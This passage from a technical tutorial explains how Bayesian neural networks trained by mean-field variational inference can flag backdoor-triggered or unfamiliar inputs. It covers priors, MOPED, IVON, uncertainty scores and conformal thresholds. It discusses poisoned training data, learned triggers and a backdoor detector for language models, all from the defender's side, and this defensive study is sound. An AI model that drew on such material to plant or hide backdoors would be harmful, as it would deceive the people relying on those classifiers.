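The scale mixture of Blundell and colleagues, which gave their best MNIST result, also has heavy tails:

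$$p(w_i) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(w_i;\,0,\,\sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(w_i;\,0,\,\sigma_2^2)$$

One component is wide and allows a few large weights, while the other is narrow and holds most weights near zero. The values of π, σ₁ and σ₂ were chosen by cross-validation, because learning them during training gave worse results. The prior has few parameters, so it can adapt much faster than the posterior. When learned, it fitted the poor initial weights, and the penalty then discouraged the network from moving away from them.

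Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, used a mixture prior on MNIST, with π = 0.75, σ₁ = 0.1 and σ₂ = 0.5, and a Gaussian prior on CIFAR-10. Mutual information was a much weaker score on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to the less flexible prior. I don't think their experiments can support that explanation.

 The penalty for a mixture has no exact formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound, the weighted average of the penalties for the two Gaussians. Written out, that bound is the penalty for a single Gaussian plus a constant:

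$$\sum_{k} \pi_k\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma_k^2)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,s^2)\big) + \text{const}, \qquad \frac{1}{s^2} = \frac{0.75}{0.1^2} + \frac{0.25}{0.5^2} = 76$$

The constant has no gradient, so the MNIST network in effect trained with a plain Gaussian prior of standard deviation 0.115. The two experiments also differed in dataset, architecture and starting values, any of which could explain the gap. (The sampled estimate of the penalty that Blundell and colleagues used keeps the mixture intact.)

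### MOPED

MOPED, the method behind the 86.7% in the video experiment, takes the prior from a trained network. The first stage trains an ordinary network of the same design and records its weights ŵ. The second stage runs MFVI with the following prior and starting values:

$$p(w_i) = \mathcal{N}(\hat{w}_i,\,1), \qquad \mu_i = \hat{w}_i, \qquad \rho_i = \log\big(e^{\delta|\hat{w}_i|} - 1\big)$$

The formula for ρ inverts the softplus function, so each weight starts with a standard deviation of δ|ŵ|, which is a fraction δ of the weight's size. With δ = 0.1, a weight of 0.2 starts with a standard deviation of 0.02. Making the noise proportional helps because the weights of a large network differ greatly in size, and noise that is harmless for a large weight could swamp a small one. Training can then change the standard deviations.

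| Network and task | Ordinary | Plain MFVI | MFVI with MOPED |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet, MNIST digits | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| VGGish, urban sounds | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-101 C3D, video | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |

In these accuracies from Krishnan and colleagues, plain MFVI fails on the two largest networks. MOPED changes both the centre of the prior and the starting point at once, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

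When ŵ comes from the same training set, the data are used twice, once in the prior and once in the likelihood. If the training set is poisoned, the prior is also centred on a network that may already contain the backdoor, and the penalty discourages moving away from it. Raina instead took ŵ from a network trained on ImageNet. This avoids the double counting, but the defender has to trust whoever supplied the weights.

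### Turning down the penalty

Many implementations multiply the divergence from the prior by a factor β below 1. Raina used a β of 0.1 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kingma and colleagues divided the divergence by 3 in one variant. That variant seemed to prevent underfitting and beat the other dropout methods they tested.

Some arithmetic suggests why people do this. A weight with a standard deviation of 0.0067 under a prior with s = 0.1 adds at least 2.2 to the penalty. If all of the roughly 273,000 weights in the table's ResNet-20 were this narrow, the penalty would be about 600,000. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3 per image, or 115,000 over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Even a perfect classifier would remove only that 115,000, which is enough to offset the penalty for narrowing about a fifth of the weights. With β = 0.1, the penalty for narrowing all of them is 60,000,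 so doing so can lower the total loss.

The factor changes the balance that fixes each variance:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2} = \frac{1}{s^2} + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\right]$$

With β = 0.1, the curvature of the data loss is weighted ten times as heavily. For the same curvature, a weight that the data constrain strongly has about a tenth of the variance, while one that the data do not constrain keeps the prior's variance. In the favourable version of the two-weight model, where all the training inputs are at (1, 0), the ratio of the unseen input's variance to the familiar one's rises from 10 to 91. In the diagonal version, the variances for both inputs fall from 0.38 to 0.042, so their scores are still equal. A smaller β can therefore widen the difference between familiar and unseen inputs only if the independence assumption has not already removed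 it.

Dividing the whole objective by β gives the ordinary ELBO with the likelihood raised to the power 1/β, so the fit still approximates a Bayesian posterior, though not the original one. With β = 0.1, each of Raina's 48,000 MNIST training images counts ten times. The spread between sampled networks no longer measures what the data and the prior imply about the weights, and it depends partly on β, a tuning parameter. A detector can tolerate this better than most applications because it only has to rank inputs and can set its threshold on clean examples.

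Averaging the data loss without changing the penalty's divisor (the mistake described at step 4 of the training loop) has the same effect as setting β to the batch size. With batches of 256, the penalty is 256 times too heavy.

### Starting values, Bayesian layers and cost

The starting standard deviations should be small. On MNIST, Raina drew initial values of ρ from around −5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0067. A unit with 1,000 inputs of size 1 then receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2. At ρ = 0 that figure would be 22, and the gradients would depend very little on the images. Kingma and colleagues found that training could get stuck where the noise was large relative to the weights, because the gradients there were too noisy for it to escape. They prevented this by capping each weight's standard deviation at the absolute value of its mean.

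Only some of the layers need to be Bayesian. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, but its last layer has only 5,120 for ten classes. If only that layer has a distribution over its weights, a detector can compute the earlier layers once per image and resample the last one with little extra compute. The drawback is that all the sampled networks share the same features. If the fixed layers turn a triggered image into features typical of a "4", the sampled networks will all classify it as a 4, no matter how uncertain the weights in the earlier layers should have been.

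Making every layer Bayesian doubles the parameters and requires a full forward pass for each sample. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of samples. Raina and Schmah report inference times of 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for Bayesian scores with 500 samples, compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for scores from ordinary networks.

### Very wide networks can ignore the data

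The penalty can defeat the fit even when the optimiser works perfectly. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, prove that as a network gets wider, the predictions of its best mean-field fit return to those of the prior. The theorem has these conditions:

- The network is fully connected, with any fixed number of layers, and divides each hidden layer's contribution to the next layer by the square root of the width.
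- Every weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1.
- The activation function is odd, meaning that φ(−z) = −φ(z), and has bounded slope. The hyperbolic tangent qualifies.
- The labels have Gaussian noise of fixed variance.
- The dataset stays the same while the width goes to infinity.

The proof starts from the fact that the best fit q* has an ELBO at least as high as the prior's own. The prior has zero divergence from itself, so rearranging gives

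$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p) \le \mathbb{E}_{q^*}[\log p(D \mid w)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(D \mid w)]$$

The right side is the improvement in fit over the prior. It cannot exceed some constant that depends on the dataset but not on the width, because the first term is bounded above and the second converges as the network grows. The same constant therefore bounds the total divergence of the network, however many weights it has.

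Moving the means away from zero uses up the budget, since half the sum of the squared means cannot exceed the divergence. With an odd activation and zero-mean incoming weights, a hidden unit's average output is exactly zero. The network therefore has to move the means in both layers to make a nonzero average prediction. For one hidden layer of width H and an input x with d entries, this leads to

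$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{q}[f(x)]\big| \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{H}}\left(1 + \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

With a fixed budget, the right side goes to zero as H grows. A similar bound forces the variance of the predictions toward the prior's. With Gaussian noise, the fit to the data depends only on the mean and variance of the predictions, so the improvement in fit over the prior also goes to zero, and so does the divergence. The exact posterior avoids this problem because its weights can be correlated, which lets it fit the data in the same limit.

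A detector built on such a fit would fail in the same way as one built on the linear model with 1,024 weights. It is uncertain how close practical networks come to this. If the divergence is 100 and ‖x‖/√d is 1, the bound above guarantees an average prediction below 0.1 only once the width reaches 16 million. The effect can appear at much smaller widths. With two training points, labelled −1 and +1, Coker and colleagues found average predictions within about 0.01 of the prior's at widths above 1,000. A larger dataset allows a larger divergence, so the effect appears at greater widths.

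The theorem does not cover ReLU, the most common activation, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU's average output is positive even under the prior, so giving each of the H output weights a mean of 1/√H shifts the prediction by an amount that does not shrink with width, while adding only 0.5 to the divergence. Coker and colleagues use this to construct a dataset that a wide ReLU network does fit. On their other datasets, wider ReLU networks tended to fit worse, whether or not they were returning to the prior. For classification with a logistic likelihood, they prove that the mean and variance of the network's output return to the prior's, but only conjecture that the whole distribution does.

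The budget argument may also explain why two of the earlier remedies help. Setting β = 0.1 makes the budget ten times larger, and MOPED centres the prior on trained weights, so the means add nothing to the KL term while they stay at those values.

### How far the method now scales

For years the usual view was that variational training did not work on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, give strong evidence against it with an optimiser called IVON. It fits the same independent Gaussians but does not train ρ by gradient steps. Instead it estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight from the sampled noise, keeps a running average h, and computes the standard deviation directly:

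$$\hat{h} = g\,\frac{w - \mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda(h + c)}}$$

Here g is the gradient of the average loss, c is the weight decay and λ is normally the number of training examples. The second formula is the balance equation, with λh as the curvature of the total data loss and λc as the prior's 1/s². IVON also divides each step in μ by h + c, so it takes smaller steps where the loss curves sharply. An extra term in the running average keeps h + c positive even when a noisy estimate is negative.

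IVON stores three numbers per weight (the mean, h and a running average of the gradient), as many as the standard optimiser Adam, and takes almost the same time. Shen and colleagues used it to train a GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights from scratch. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 12.6, compared with 13.0 with AdamW, a common version of Adam. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.5% accuracy with IVON and 75.2% with AdamW. Stochastic gradient descent, the fairer comparison, reached 76.6%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.022 with IVON and 0.038 with gradient descent. Shen and colleagues kept λ at the size of the training set except when finetuning on small datasets, so a reduced penalty is not always necessary.

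*A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses IVON to measure epistemic uncertainty in models that learn from examples in their input, and likewise reports that IVON is about as computationally demanding as Adam. Finetuning can reduce the number of distributions further by fitting them only to low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen network. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 66,000 weights instead of 17 million, but differences between the samples' predictions then don't reflect uncertainty about the frozen weights.

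Mean-field training is therefore practical for networks with hundreds of millions of weights, far more than an image classifier usually needs. But good accuracy and calibration on familiar data don't show that predictions vary more between samples on strange inputs. IVON still uses an independent Gaussian for each weight, so it can't represent correlations between weights.

### Checking the fit

A failed fit can produce scores that look reasonable, so it is worth running a few checks before using them.

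| Check | Sign of failure | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare each σ with the prior's s | Nearly all are equal to s | The penalty outweighs the data |
| Compare each σ with its starting value | Nearly all ratios are close to 1 | Training barely moved ρ |
| Compare samples on clean images and on random noise | They agree almost perfectly on both | σ is too small |
| Compare accuracy with an ordinary network's | It is several points lower | The penalty is too heavy or the gradients are too noisy |
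| Compare the accuracy of the means with that of single samples | The means do well and the samples badly | σ is too large |

Some weights should stay at the prior, such as those connected to pixels that are always black. Others return to it because the fit has switched off a hidden unit by shrinking its outgoing weights tightly to zero, so the unit's incoming weights no longer affect the output. A whole layer at the prior is a warning sign if accuracy is also poor.

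Standard deviations stuck at their starting values are easier to miss, because the network can still predict accurately. Under plain gradient descent, while σ is small, the penalty raises ρ by only about the learning rate on each pass through the data. At a learning rate of 0.001, 200 passes raise ρ only from −5 to −4.8. Adam rescales its steps and can move ρ much faster, but isn't guaranteed to.

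Raina's CIFAR-10 network illustrates the third check. It used MOPED with δ = 0.01, which starts each standard deviation at 1% of its weight. At test time, Raina multiplied the final layer's standard deviations by 100 to get more variation between samples. If they had stayed near their starting values, this would have made them about as large as the weights. Such a multiplier restores the variation, but the relative sizes of the standard deviations could still come from the initialisation instead of the data.

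The Bayesian network should be at least as accurate as an ordinary network, and it can be more accurate when there is little data. With 500 MNIST training images, Raina and Schmah report 92.6% accuracy for the Bayesian network and 84.2% for the ordinary one. With 5,000 images, they report 97.9% and 97.0%.

The most direct test for dependence on the starting values is to train again with initial standard deviations ten times larger or smaller. If the two fits rank the same held-out inputs very differently, the score depends partly on the initialisation.

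## Turning sampled networks into a suspicion score

To score an input, a detector draws T complete networks from the fitted distribution, runs the input through each and reduces the results to one number:

1. Draw T weight settings, sampling every weight from its own Gaussian.
2. Run the input through each of the T networks. For each network i, record the logits (the last layer's raw outputs, one per class) and the probabilities pᵢ that the softmax function makes from them.
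3. Average the probabilities over the T networks to get p̄. The class with the highest average is the prediction.
4. Compute the score from p̄ and the individual pᵢ, or from the logits.

The average in step 3 has to come after the softmax because p̄ estimates the posterior average of the probabilities. Averaging the logits first gives a different result, though one of the scores below is designed to use averaged logits.

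It helps to draw the T networks once and reuse them for every input, because with fresh draws an image near the threshold might raise an alarm on one run and not on the next. Forty copies of a ResNet-18 take about 1.8 gigabytes. A machine without room for them can store the random seeds instead and regenerate the weights as needed.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over K classes:

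$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes are equally likely. The maximum is 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. (Some papers use base-2 logarithms, which make every value 1.44 times larger, so a threshold copied from one of them needs converting.)

The usual scores come from applying this formula before and after the averaging:

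$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{predictive entropy}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i)}_{\text{expected entropy}}, \qquad \text{mutual information} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i)$$

Predictive entropy is therefore the sum of mutual information and expected entropy, which is the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. To see what the difference consists of, write p̄ outside the logarithm as an average over networks, then add and subtract ln pᵢₖ:

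$$H(\bar p) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\ln \bar p_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i H(p_i) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\ln\frac{p_{ik}}{\bar p_k}$$

The last term is the average KL divergence from each network's prediction to the mean prediction. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identifies it as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much several distributions differ. It is never negative and is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities.

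The name "mutual information" refers to the information the true label would give about the weights. As Raina shows, learning that the label is y multiplies the posterior probability of a weight setting by p(y | x, w) / p(y | x, D), the probability that setting gives to y divided by the average over the posterior. If every setting gives y the same probability, the posterior does not change. Mutual information is the expected size of this change, measured as a KL divergence. It is also called BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, after the practice of choosing which examples to label next by how much their labels are expected to reveal about the weights.

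### Three inputs with two classes

Suppose a classifier only has to tell a 4 from a 9. The table gives the scores for three possible sets of predictions, with the probability of "4" first.

| Predictions of the sampled networks | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All give (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half give (0.99, 0.01), half give (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
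| All give (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first row resembles the predictions for a scrawled digit, and the second is what the detection hypothesis predicts for a picture of a shoe. The two rows have the same predictive entropy but different mutual information. Learning the scrawl's true label would not favour any network. For the shoe, a label of "4" would multiply the weight of half the networks by 1.98 and the weight of the other half by 0.02.

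An ordinary, clearly written 4 would produce probabilities like those in the third row, and so would a 9 carrying a trigger that the networks have learned well, if the attacker's label is "4". Every network then gives both images the same probabilities, so no score computed from those probabilities can tell the images apart.

Averages for real classifiers are usually much lower than the 0.637 in the second row. In *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) used MFVI with MOPED on networks that classify videos as real or fake. On pooled fakes from five generators, a Bayesian ResNet-18 had an average predictive entropy of 0.037 and an average mutual information of 0.018. For a motion-based detector, the averages were 0.182 and 0.007. Disagreement between samples made up about half of the first network's predictive entropy but only 4% of the second's, so a threshold suited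 to one would not suit the other.

Sampled networks can also agree on wrong answers without any trigger. When Kose and colleagues left one generator's fakes out of training, the ResNet-18 was right only 18% of the time on that generator, with an average mutual information of 0.090. When they left out a different generator, it was right 71% of the time, but the average mutual information was higher, at 0.151.

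### How many samples

With a finite T, the estimate of mutual information tends to be too low. Expected entropy is a plain average, so its estimate is right on average. Predictive entropy is a concave function of the averaged probabilities, so random error in those probabilities lowers its estimate on average. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus expected entropy, so its estimate is too low by the same amount on average.

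An approximation from Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, gives the size of the error. They expand the entropy around the mean prediction and keep the second-order term:

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

Averaging T independent networks leaves a variance of Var(pₖ)/T in each averaged probability. Putting that into the same expansion lowers the predictive entropy by about 1/T of the mutual information. For the conflicting predictions in the second row, where the true value is 0.637, the average estimates are:

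| Number of sampled networks | Average estimate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.319 |
| 10 | 0.586 |
| 40 | 0.625 |
| 500 | 0.636 |

The approximation is rough when the networks disagree strongly. It gives 0.480 for this input. Toure and Stephens use skewness to check when the approximation is unreliable, but the predictions here are symmetric, so the check gives zero and doesn't detect the error. The exact formula takes just as little computation, so there is little reason to use the approximation as a detector's main score. Its advantage is that each class has its own term, so a reviewer can see which labels the networks disagree about. The exact formula also splits by class, though a class with a very small average probability contributes little to it.

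The estimate also cannot exceed ln T. Each network contributes 1/T of the average, so p̄ₖ is at least pᵢₖ/T and the ratio inside the logarithm is at most T. Mutual information itself cannot exceed ln K, so with ten classes the ln T limit matters only below ten samples. With 1,000 classes and 40 samples, the estimate cannot exceed 3.69, while the mutual information could be as high as 6.91.

For ranking inputs, downward bias matters less than random error, because it shrinks every score by a similar fraction if T is the same throughout. Random error is worst when only a few networks disagree with the rest. Suppose 98% of the networks give (0.99, 0.01) and 2% give the reverse, so the true mutual information is 0.077. With 40 samples, there is a 45% chance of drawing none of the 2% and getting an estimate of exactly zero. With 500, the chance is about 1 in 24,000. Wimmer and colleagues raise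 the same concern about ensembles of five to ten networks, which are likely to miss low-probability predictions.

Subedar and colleagues use 40 samples, which is enough to estimate strong disagreement to within a few per cent on average. But if only a small fraction of networks disagree, 40 samples may include none of them, while Raina's 500 would probably include some. Such rare disagreement could be the only kind left once the networks have mostly learned a trigger.

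In classification, the entropy can be computed by summing over a short list of classes. For outputs that cannot be listed, *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives a nested estimator that also samples the output, which adds a second source of random error.

### What the softmax hides

For two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the gap between the two logits. If one network produces a gap of 0 and another a gap of 1, the probabilities of the first class are 0.5 and 0.73, and the mutual information is 0.029. If the gaps are 10 and 20, both probabilities exceed 0.9999 and the mutual information is 0.000016. The gaps in the second pair differ by ten times as much, but its score is about 1,800 times lower.

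This happens because probabilities have little room to vary near 0 and 1. Toure and Stephens note that a probability with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), however much the logits vary. They divide the variance by the mean to keep rare classes from disappearing. This helps when a few networks give a rare class a substantial probability, but it does not recover the lost difference in the example, where their formula gives about 0.00001.

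Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to know whether the networks predict the same class can ignore the difference between gaps of 10 and 20. But for a detector, a large spread in the logits could be a sign that the input is unfamiliar, even when every network predicts the same class.

The softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of (12, 2) and (3, −7) give the same prediction. An unfamiliar image may activate the network's features only weakly and so produce lower logits, and Raina and Schmah found this useful in practice. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so the data do not directly fix the level. Its usefulness therefore has to be tested, and could differ between architectures.

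### Scores built on the logits

The expected maximum logit, which Raina and Schmah use, averages each class's logit over the sampled networks and then takes the largest average:

$$\max_k\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} z_k(x, w_i)$$

Here z_k(x, wᵢ) is the logit of class k in network i, and a low score is suspicious. Because the score averages the logits over networks before taking the maximum over classes, disagreement over the class lowers it. For example, if one network gives logits of (10, 0) and another gives (0, 10), the averages are (5, 5) and the score is 5, whereas the average of the two maxima would be 10. The score is also low when all the networks give similarly low logits, so a low score alone doesn't show which is the cause.

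They also measure the distance from the whole vector of averaged logits to the k-th nearest such vector among the training images. If the training set is poisoned, a triggered input would probably lie close to poisoned examples, so this distance would be small. A defender who suspects poisoning would have to measure the distance to trusted clean images instead.

Raina's disagreement score looks only at the predicted class ŷ. It takes that class's logit from each network, replaces negative values with a tiny positive constant, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one:

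$$z_i^* = \begin{cases} z_{\hat y}(x, w_i) & \text{if positive}\\ 10^{-15} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \eta_i = \frac{z_i^*}{\sum_j z_j^*}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \eta_i^2}$$

Despite its name, the score is highest when the networks agree. It equals T when all T logits are equal and is close to 1 when one network's logit is much larger than the others. With four networks, logits of 8, 8, 8 and 8 give a score of 4, and logits of 12, 10, 8 and 2 give 3.28. Low values are suspicious, so code that flags high values for every score would flag the wrong predictions with this one.

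The formula comes from importance sampling, where it estimates how many samples remain useful after reweighting. Earlier work on Bayesian autoencoders applied it to likelihoods. If the score used class probabilities instead of logits, each η would be a sampled network's share of the posterior after conditioning on the predicted label being correct. Logits are not probabilities, so this interpretation does not hold for them, and Raina presents them as a proxy.

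Writing m for the mean of the truncated logits and d for their standard deviation, the score simplifies to

$$\text{score} = \frac{T}{1 + (d/m)^2}$$

The score therefore measures the spread relative to the mean. With 500 networks and a standard deviation of 2, an input with a mean logit of 10 scores 481, and one with a mean logit of 4 scores 400. The second looks more suspicious despite having the same spread. Adding 10 to all its logits would raise its score to 490 without changing any class probability. If this score beats mutual information in a test, part of the gain may come from the level of the logits rather than from measuring disagreement better. Comparing it with the expected maximum logit on the same inputs would help separate these two effects.

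Raina tests two more scores on the same quantities. The first is weight entropy, the entropy of the η values, and low values are suspicious. The second is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the truncated logits, and high values are suspicious. When d is small compared with m, weight entropy is close to ln T − d²/2m² and the standard deviation is close to d/m, so all three scores rank inputs almost identically. They differ when a logit is negative. Among 500 logits near 10, one truncated logit lowers the disagreement score by about 1 but raises the standard deviation of the logs to about 1.6, eight times the value for a relative spread of 20%.

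### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the decomposition but argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than lack of knowledge. In a two-class problem, a learner with no information about the probability of the first class might assign a uniform distribution to values from 0 to 1. Its mutual information is ln 2 − 0.5 = 0.193, only 28% of the maximum. Its expected entropy is 0.5, so most of its uncertainty counts as aleatoric before it has seen any data. The learner from the earlier example, which has ruled out every value except 0 and 1, has the maximum mutual information of 0.693 even though it has more information about the probability.

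They also object that the score changes when a belief shifts without becoming wider. A uniform belief from 0.3 to 0.7 gives a score of 0.027, while one from 0.45 to 0.85 gives 0.030. (They report 0.04 and 0.08 in base-2 units, but the integrals come to 0.039 and 0.043.) Toure and Stephens defend this sensitivity. A score that did not depend on location would treat a change in probability from 0.01 to 0.05 like one from 0.50 to 0.54, even though the first makes the rare class five times as likely.

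Intuitions also differ about the first example. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) adopts revised axioms under which epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when belief is split evenly between certain, opposite answers. Mutual information is greatest in that case, as these axioms require. Axioms can't settle the disagreement, because each side chooses ones that match its own intuition.

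Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, offer a better reply, which is that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the loss one cares about. They take labels drawn from the model's own predictions and charge each one according to how unlikely it is under the true class probabilities π. With the logarithmic loss, the average charge splits exactly into three terms:

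$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_k p_{ik}\ln \pi_k = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\pi) + \text{mutual information} + \text{expected entropy}$$

Mutual information appears as the variance term when prediction error is split into bias and variance. With squared error as the loss, that term would be an ordinary variance instead. The measures therefore disagree because they come from different losses, and there is no need to decide which one captures ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly argues from decision theory that two people facing different decisions need not use the same measure.

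This is a good answer to the objection that mutual information is arbitrary, but it does not make mutual information the right score for a detector, whose losses are missed attacks and false alarms. The detector also cannot compute the first term, which requires the true probabilities, and that term can account for nearly all of the error. If the true probabilities for the triggered 9 in the third row of the table are 0.01 for "4" and 0.99 for "9", the three terms add up to 4.56. The first term contributes 4.50, expected entropy 0.06 and mutual information 0.

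Mutual information can also be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, although it is commonly said to show this. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that the estimate can be poor even in simple models with exact inference, because a model trained on little data simulates future data badly. Yet in the paper's active-learning experiments, choosing training examples by mutual information worked better than choosing them by predictive entropy. The paper suggests that this is because mutual information tracks how much the next label will reveal about the weights, which is a short-term quantity. Success at choosing training data is therefore weak evidence that the score measures how much uncertainty more data would remove in the long run.

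*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that disagreement among separately trained networks can depend on the training procedure instead of on what remains unknown given the data. When the training objective completely determines the prediction, disagreement is zero even if real uncertainty remains. When the networks fit a fixed dataset exactly, the variance of their predictions on a new input is proportional to the square of the scale of their random initial weights. These theorems do not cover mean-field samples, but the prior's standard deviation has a similar role there.

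The objection about conflict is weaker when the goal is to flag inputs, because the detection hypothesis predicts conflict. The objection matters again if an unfamiliar image makes each sampled network unsure on its own. If every network gave a shoe equal probabilities for the ten digits, predictive entropy would be at its maximum of 2.303 and mutual information would be zero.

Wimmer and colleagues found experimentally that the sampling method affects which score rises. They trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network, almost all the added uncertainty appeared as mutual information, whereas with an ensemble of separately trained networks, expected entropy rose too. Toure and Stephens likewise conclude from their tests that the quality of the posterior approximation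 affects the uncertainty estimates at least as much as the choice of score. All these scores come from the same T forward passes, so a defender can record and compare them all before choosing one.

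## Setting the threshold and measuring the detector

A mutual information of 0.05 can be ordinary for one network and alarming for another, so the threshold has to come from the network's own scores. The defender scores a set of trusted clean images that played no part in training, then picks a value that only a small share of them exceed. (For scores where low values are suspicious, such as the expected maximum logit, flip the sign first.)

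### A threshold from clean scores

Suppose the defender has n clean scores, sorted from lowest to highest, and accepts a false-alarm rate of α. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, a paper on detecting adversarial examples, set the threshold at the k-th score, rounding k up to a whole number:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 999 clean images and α = 5%, k is 950, so 49 clean images score above the threshold. A new clean image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Fifty of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any distribution of scores and any quality of posterior approximation, as long as the new image comes from the same source as the clean set. A 5% rate needs at least 19 clean images and a 1% rate at least 99, because k is larger than n for smaller sets.

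The 5% is an average over all the clean sets the defender might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the false-alarm rate for one particular set. It is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For a target of 5%, this gives the following ranges:

| Clean images | False-alarm rate for the middle 90% of clean sets |
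| --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% to 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% |

The relative spread is roughly one over the square root of nα, the number of clean images expected to score above the threshold. A 1% target therefore needs five times as many clean images as a 5% target to reach the same relative precision.

The detection rate cannot be measured on clean images. Even a random score has a 5% false-alarm rate under this procedure, but it catches only 5% of triggered inputs.

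### When the clean set is wrong

A threshold set on training images, the easiest clean images to find, is too low. Sampled networks agree most closely on the images used to fit them, so fresh clean images tend to score higher. Balachandran (2026) measured this error for detectors that work on a network's features in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, thresholds from training data gave a rate of 19.4% on average, while thresholds from held-out test data gave 10.0%.

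The "clean" set may also contain bad images that nobody noticed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images are bad and the target is 5%. If every bad image scores higher than every good one, the threshold falls in the middle of the bad scores, and the detector misses about half of new bad inputs. If the bad images have the lowest scores instead, as triggered inputs sometimes do, the false-alarm rate rises only to about 5.6%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found too few alarms on nine datasets, as happens when bad inputs mostly score high. They recommend checking the highest-scoring images by hand and removing only the confirmed bad ones. Removing all the high-scoring images without checking them also discards good ones and pushes the false-alarm rate above the target.

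Live traffic can differ from the clean set without any attack. For example, *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a backdoor detector for language models that scores prompts by an acceptance rate, which drops when a prompt is triggered. On clean prompts, the rate averaged 0.83 for a set of maths problems and 0.68 for a set of news articles. The triggered average was far below both, so the detector's signal was still present when the subject changed, but a threshold suited to the maths problems could raise many false alarms on the news articles. *SpecGuard* recommends recalibrating on representative traffic instead of building a new detector.

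The defender also has to decide which shifted inputs belong in the clean set. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a dispute over images whose appearance has changed but which still belong to one of the classifier's classes. Some researchers want the classifier to handle all of these and the detector to flag only new classes. The paper argues that damage to an image can make the task itself ill-posed, in which case the detector is right to flag it. The clean set should probably include slightly blurred digits but not digits blurred beyond recognition.

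If the defender recalibrates automatically on live traffic and keeps only the inputs that the detector did not flag, each round removes the highest clean scores and lowers the next threshold. Starting from 5%, the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75% after one round and 14.3% after two, even if all the traffic is clean.

Keeping the flagged inputs avoids this, but then a rise in the scores could come from harmless drift or from an attack. Balachandran proves that unlabelled data is not always enough to distinguish the two. Suppose 50 of 1,000 live inputs are bad and look exactly like the highest-scoring 10% of the 950 good ones. The suspicious region then contains 95 good inputs and 50 bad ones, or 145 in total. If all 1,000 inputs were clean, a 10% false-alarm target would allow only 100 flags. A rule without labels has to behave the same way in both cases, so it catches at most 100/145, or 69%,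 of the bad inputs.

### Measures that do not fix a threshold

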